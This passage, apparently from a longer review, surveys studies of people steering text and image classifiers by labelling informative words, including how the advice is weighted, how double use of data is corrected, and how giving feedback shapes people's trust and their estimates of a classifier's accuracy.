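The results are better when people tell a classifier which words to rely on, a method called feature labelling. For example, a person might mark "orbit" as a sign that a message is about space. *End-User Feature Labeling* (Wong, Oberst and colleagues, 2011) describes earlier work by Raghavan and colleagues in which labelling a word took about a fifth as long as labelling a document. The method helped most when there were few labelled documents. Wu and colleagues point out that this work used at most 50 documents and had no separate development and test sets,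 so it is hard to judge how well the gains would carry over to new documents.

Wong and colleagues first tested feature labelling with an oracle, a program that supplies ideal answers in place of a person. For each topic, it chose the ten words that best predicted the topic across the whole collection. With 24 labelled messages from four internet newsgroups, labelling these words raised F1 from 0.652 to 0.777. On a collection of Reuters news reports, F1 rose from 0.545 to 0.824. These figures are inflated because the oracle chose its words using the test documents' labels.

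The researchers then asked 43 people, mostly students and none in computer science, to do the same job. Each had 12 minutes to read 24 labelled messages about computers, things for sale, medicine and space, and could highlight anything that seemed typical of a topic. They made an average of 32 suggestions each, and about 60% of the suggestions were words the classifier already used. The others included phrases such as "space shuttle" and combinations such as "cold" with "flu".

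The participants' advice significantly improved the classifier, though less than the oracle's. On a standard measure of how informative a word is about the topic, the participants' suggestions averaged 0.035 and the oracle's averaged 0.078. The oracle's top word for medicine was "writes", which no participant chose. It probably comes from the line that introduces a quotation in a reply, so it may reflect how people in that newsgroup posted in April 1993 more than it reflects medicine. An oracle's excellent advice for one collection can therefore be useless for another.

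Das, Moore and colleagues (2013), also in a paper titled *End-User Feature Labeling*, extended the method to use unlabelled messages. They found that adding unlabelled messages sometimes made the classifier worse, while adding people's advice consistently improved it. Their user study had the same procedure and number of participants (43) as the earlier paper's and is apparently the same study, so the two papers shouldn't count as independent confirmations.

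### How the program uses the advice

Wong and colleagues' program doesn't simply raise the weight of a suggested word. It fits a new classifier for each incoming message and gives more influence to the labelled messages that resemble it. The advice changes what counts as a resemblance. For a new message x and labelled messages on topic y, the program calculates

$$s(x, y) = \sum_{k \in A_y} x_k - \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{k \in A_{\text{other}}} x_k$$

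Here x_k is the value of word k in the new message, A_y is the set of words the person linked to topic y, A_other is the set linked only to other topics, and M is the number of topics. A higher result makes the labelled messages on that topic count as closer to the new message.

Suppose someone has linked "orbit" to space and "sale" to things for sale, and a new message has values of 0.5 for "orbit" and 0.3 for "sale". With four topics, the result is 0.40 for space (0.5 − 0.3/3), 0.13 for things for sale (0.3 − 0.5/3), and −0.27 each for medicine and computers (−0.8/3). The labelled messages about space therefore gain the most influence. All the other words in those messages still count, so a poor suggestion probably does limited harm.

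The researchers gave the same advice to a support vector machine, another type of classifier. It multiplied the suggested words by a constant and added artificial messages that each contained only one suggested word. When the researchers used only suggestions that matched existing words, their own method improved significantly over its baseline and the support vector machine did not. The advice also made the classifier worse for more participants when the support vector machine used it.

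Both methods also needed another 24 labelled messages for tuning. Someone with so few labels might do better to train on those messages instead, though Wong and colleagues found a default setting that worked reasonably well for their own method.

### The effect of having more training data

Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *No Explainability without Accountability*, ran one experiment with a weak classifier and another with a strong one. Both were naive Bayes programs that sorted emails into hockey and baseball. Participants read 20 emails, and about a third of them named the three most useful words in each. Afterwards, the researchers raised each word's weight by 20% for the sport it suggested and lowered it by 20% for the other. Another third had only labelled the emails, and the researchers added those labels to the training data:

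| Training emails | Accuracy before | After word advice | After 20 more labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 76.5% | 86.2% | 83.6% |
| 200 | 94.4% | 95.8% | 95.1% |

The gain from word advice fell from 9.7 points with the weak classifier to 1.4 with the strong one, partly because the strong one had less room to improve. The decline is smaller as a share of errors, since the advice removed about 41% of the weak classifier's errors and 25% of the strong one's. Naming three words is more work than choosing between two sports, so the comparison with labels isn't entirely fair.

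Half the participants had seen an explanation of each prediction that highlighted the classifier's three most influential words. The improvement from their advice differed by no more than 0.2 points from that of participants who saw no explanations, which counts against the idea that people need to see a classifier's reasoning to correct it. But on this task, participants already knew that "goalie" belongs to hockey. An explanation could matter more when the misleading feature is something nobody would think of.

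The amount of training data therefore explains part of the contrast with Wu and colleagues' main result, but the studies also differed in other ways. Participants in the email and newsgroup studies told the classifier which words to use rather than which to drop, and they took those words from the texts instead of judging a list. They also saw no accuracy figures as they worked, so unlike the students who built tables with Semantic Navigator, they couldn't adjust their choices to get a score that was high by chance. No single study varied all of these factors.

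Deletion can also work when there is a specific flaw to find. The 30 practitioners improved image classifiers by removing misleading concepts, but in every case the researchers had planted a misleading object. Wu and colleagues' participants had no such flaw to find. Editing words in EluciDebug also brought no improvement over using every word. According to Smith-Renner and colleagues, user feedback lowered performance in a 2007 study by Ahn and colleagues of news services with profiles that readers could edit.

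### When people repeat what the program has told them

Suppose a program that predicts product ratings marks the phrase "buy this" as probably relevant, and a person who sees the mark agrees. If the program treats this agreement as new evidence, it may be counting its training data twice. Daee, Peltola and colleagues (2017), in *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction*, call this double use of data. The analyst in the sheep-and-horse case runs a similar risk, because the errors that suggest lowering the weight of "brown" come from the same training animals that the program then retrains on.

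Daee and colleagues tested a correction with 48 university students and researchers and analysed the data from 45 of them. The program had learned from 500 reviews of kitchen products to predict a review's star rating from 824 words and phrases. Each participant saw 70 of these and used a slider from 0 to 1 to give the probability that each was relevant. The sliders started at 0 for 23 people and at the program's own estimates for the other 22.

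The correction assumes that people combine the program's estimate with their own knowledge according to Bayes' rule, and then works backwards to find what they added. If the program's estimate is m and the person's answer is u, the person's own knowledge contributes the odds

$$\frac{A}{1-A} = \frac{u/(1-u)}{m/(1-m)}$$

An answer equal to the program's estimate gives odds of 1, so it adds nothing. The following calculations use the average answers for two entries, each taken alone:

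| Entry | Program's estimate | Average answer | Result if the answer is new evidence | Result with the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| buy this | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| recommend | 0.16 | 0.74 | 0.35 | 0.74 |

Without the correction, the program becomes more certain about "buy this" than the people were. It also gives too little weight to their opinion of "recommend", because they have already taken its low estimate into account and the program counts that estimate again.

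Since the program predicted star ratings rather than classes, the researchers measured the average squared error on 4,649 other reviews:

| Condition | Error |
|---|---|
| No advice | 1.835 |
| Sliders started at 0 | 1.749 |
| Sliders started at the program's estimate | 1.744 |
| The same answers with the correction | 1.705 |

The correction improved predictions for all 22 people in its group. Advice also helped without the correction, so using data twice reduced the benefit but did not cancel it. On average, the correction helped most for the 12 people who said they had considered the program's estimates, as one would expect if it removes information borrowed from those estimates. But the correction also gives people more authority where they disagree with the program, as with "recommend", and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

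The correction may also have removed some real knowledge. Even among people who never saw the program's estimates, answers and estimates had a correlation of 0.33, presumably because both reflected which words matter. Among people who saw the estimates, the correlation was 0.46 before the correction and about zero afterwards. If the correction had removed only what people borrowed from the estimates, some correlation should have remained.

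### Testing the display itself

Most of these studies don't show whether a visual display helps people give better advice. *Interactive Prior Elicitation of Feature Similarities for Small Sample Size Prediction* (Afrabandpey, Peltola and Kaski, 2016) compared an interactive map of words with a plain list. Ten students judged which words play similar roles in predicting a review's rating, as "good" and "excellent" do. The program then assumed that words judged to be similar should have similar weights. It had only 100 training reviews for 300 words, so it had a lot to gain from this advice.

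Each student used the map for one collection of reviews and the list for another, and made 100 judgements with each. After receiving feedback, the program could rearrange the map to bring similar words closer together. The feedback students gave using the map significantly reduced prediction error in both collections.

According to the paper's abstract, the map outperformed the list, but the difference was not significant in either collection (p = 0.73 and p = 0.56). With ten people, the study could easily have missed a real advantage. Eight of the ten felt the map had helped them, though five preferred the list.

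Most of the improvement came in the first half of the session. After that, students began to repeat themselves or judge words unrelated to ratings, and the predictions sometimes got worse. It might therefore help if a steering tool suggested stopping once a person has no more useful feedback to give.

### Changing where a bird classifier looks

Some tools let people influence one prediction without changing the model. In *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look*, Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues (2024) tested this with a classifier that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with similar parts of training photographs. The user can choose which parts are compared by selecting squares in a seven-by-seven grid. If the classifier has compared only a red bird's body and labelled it a summer tanager, including the beak may change the label to cardinal, but only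 for that photograph.

Eighteen people who knew machine learning made 1,400 decisions about whether to accept the classifier's original answer. The researchers chose the photographs so that half of those answers were wrong. In some sessions, participants saw only a fixed explanation, with matching parts from five training photographs. In others, they could also move the classifier's attention and see what happened. They did this about twice per photograph.

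Participants decided correctly 73.6% of the time when they could move the attention and 72.7% when they couldn't. Given the number of decisions, this result is compatible with a true difference of about five points in either direction. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that there was often little to correct, because most of the birds were clearly visible in the centre of the picture.

How well people did depended on what the classifier did when they moved its attention:

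| Original answer | After moving the attention | Participants who decided correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Same answer | 90.8% |
| Right | Wrong answer | 75.2% |
| Wrong | Same answer | 52.6% |
| Wrong | A different wrong answer | 62.1% |
| Wrong | Right answer | 65.4% |

Participants seem to have taken an unchanging answer as a sign that the classifier was right. This helped them when the answer was correct, but when the classifier repeated a mistake, they rejected the mistake only slightly more than half the time. The photographs may explain some of this difference, since a mistake that persists through several attempts may also be hard for a person to spot. Even when the classifier changed its answer to the correct species, more than a third of the participants' decisions accepted the original wrong answer.

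### What people think their feedback has done

In both of their experiments, each with 180 people, Smith-Renner and colleagues also asked participants what they thought of the classifier. The classifier didn't use anyone's feedback during the session, so differences in its accuracy couldn't have caused differences in their opinions.

With the weak classifier, explanations made people more frustrated and less trusting. Of those who saw explanations, 81% said the classifier wasn't good enough, compared with 26% of those who saw none. Being able to give feedback reduced the frustration and increased trust. With the strong classifier, neither explanations nor feedback affected frustration, but people who had to name words without seeing an explanation trusted the classifier less than people who had neither.

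Many participants also expected the classifier to improve by itself. In the first experiment, the researchers showed people an email that the classifier had already misclassified and asked what it would predict now. 82% of those who had given feedback thought it would get the email right, as did 53% of those who had given none. Some in the second group said that such programs learn from their mistakes.

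In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) asked people to estimate a program's accuracy as they reviewed its results. In the first experiment, 107 people checked 90 images from a program that supposedly detected faces. Some only said whether each result was right, while others also corrected the boxes around the faces. The researchers had prepared all the results by hand so that 80% were right in every round, but they told some participants that the program was learning from them.

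Participants' estimates nevertheless fell between the first round and the third. Those who corrected boxes also thought the program had changed more for the worse. Neither trust nor estimated accuracy differed significantly between people who corrected boxes and those who didn't, although the paper's abstract says that giving feedback on such a task lowered trust and perceived accuracy. In an earlier version of the experiment, the program actually improved for some participants and got worse for others, but this also had no significant effect.

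In the other two experiments, one with 144 crowd workers and one with 94 students, a program classified textbook passages as history or computer science. Some participants gave no feedback, some corrected the topic, and some also edited the list of five words behind each prediction. The program's accuracy again stayed at 80%, but this time participants' estimates of it rose from round to round. The second of these experiments varied the order of the passages, and the estimates still rose.

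Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that spending time on obvious mistakes, such as a box around something that isn't a face, makes those mistakes easier to remember. When the task was to judge which words matter most in a passage, which is partly a matter of opinion, they suggest that people compared the program's reasoning with their own and gradually accepted it. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments also differed in material and length. The estimates rose even among people who gave no feedback, so time with the program may be enough to raise them. A participant's report that a classifier improved after steering is therefore weak evidence that it did.
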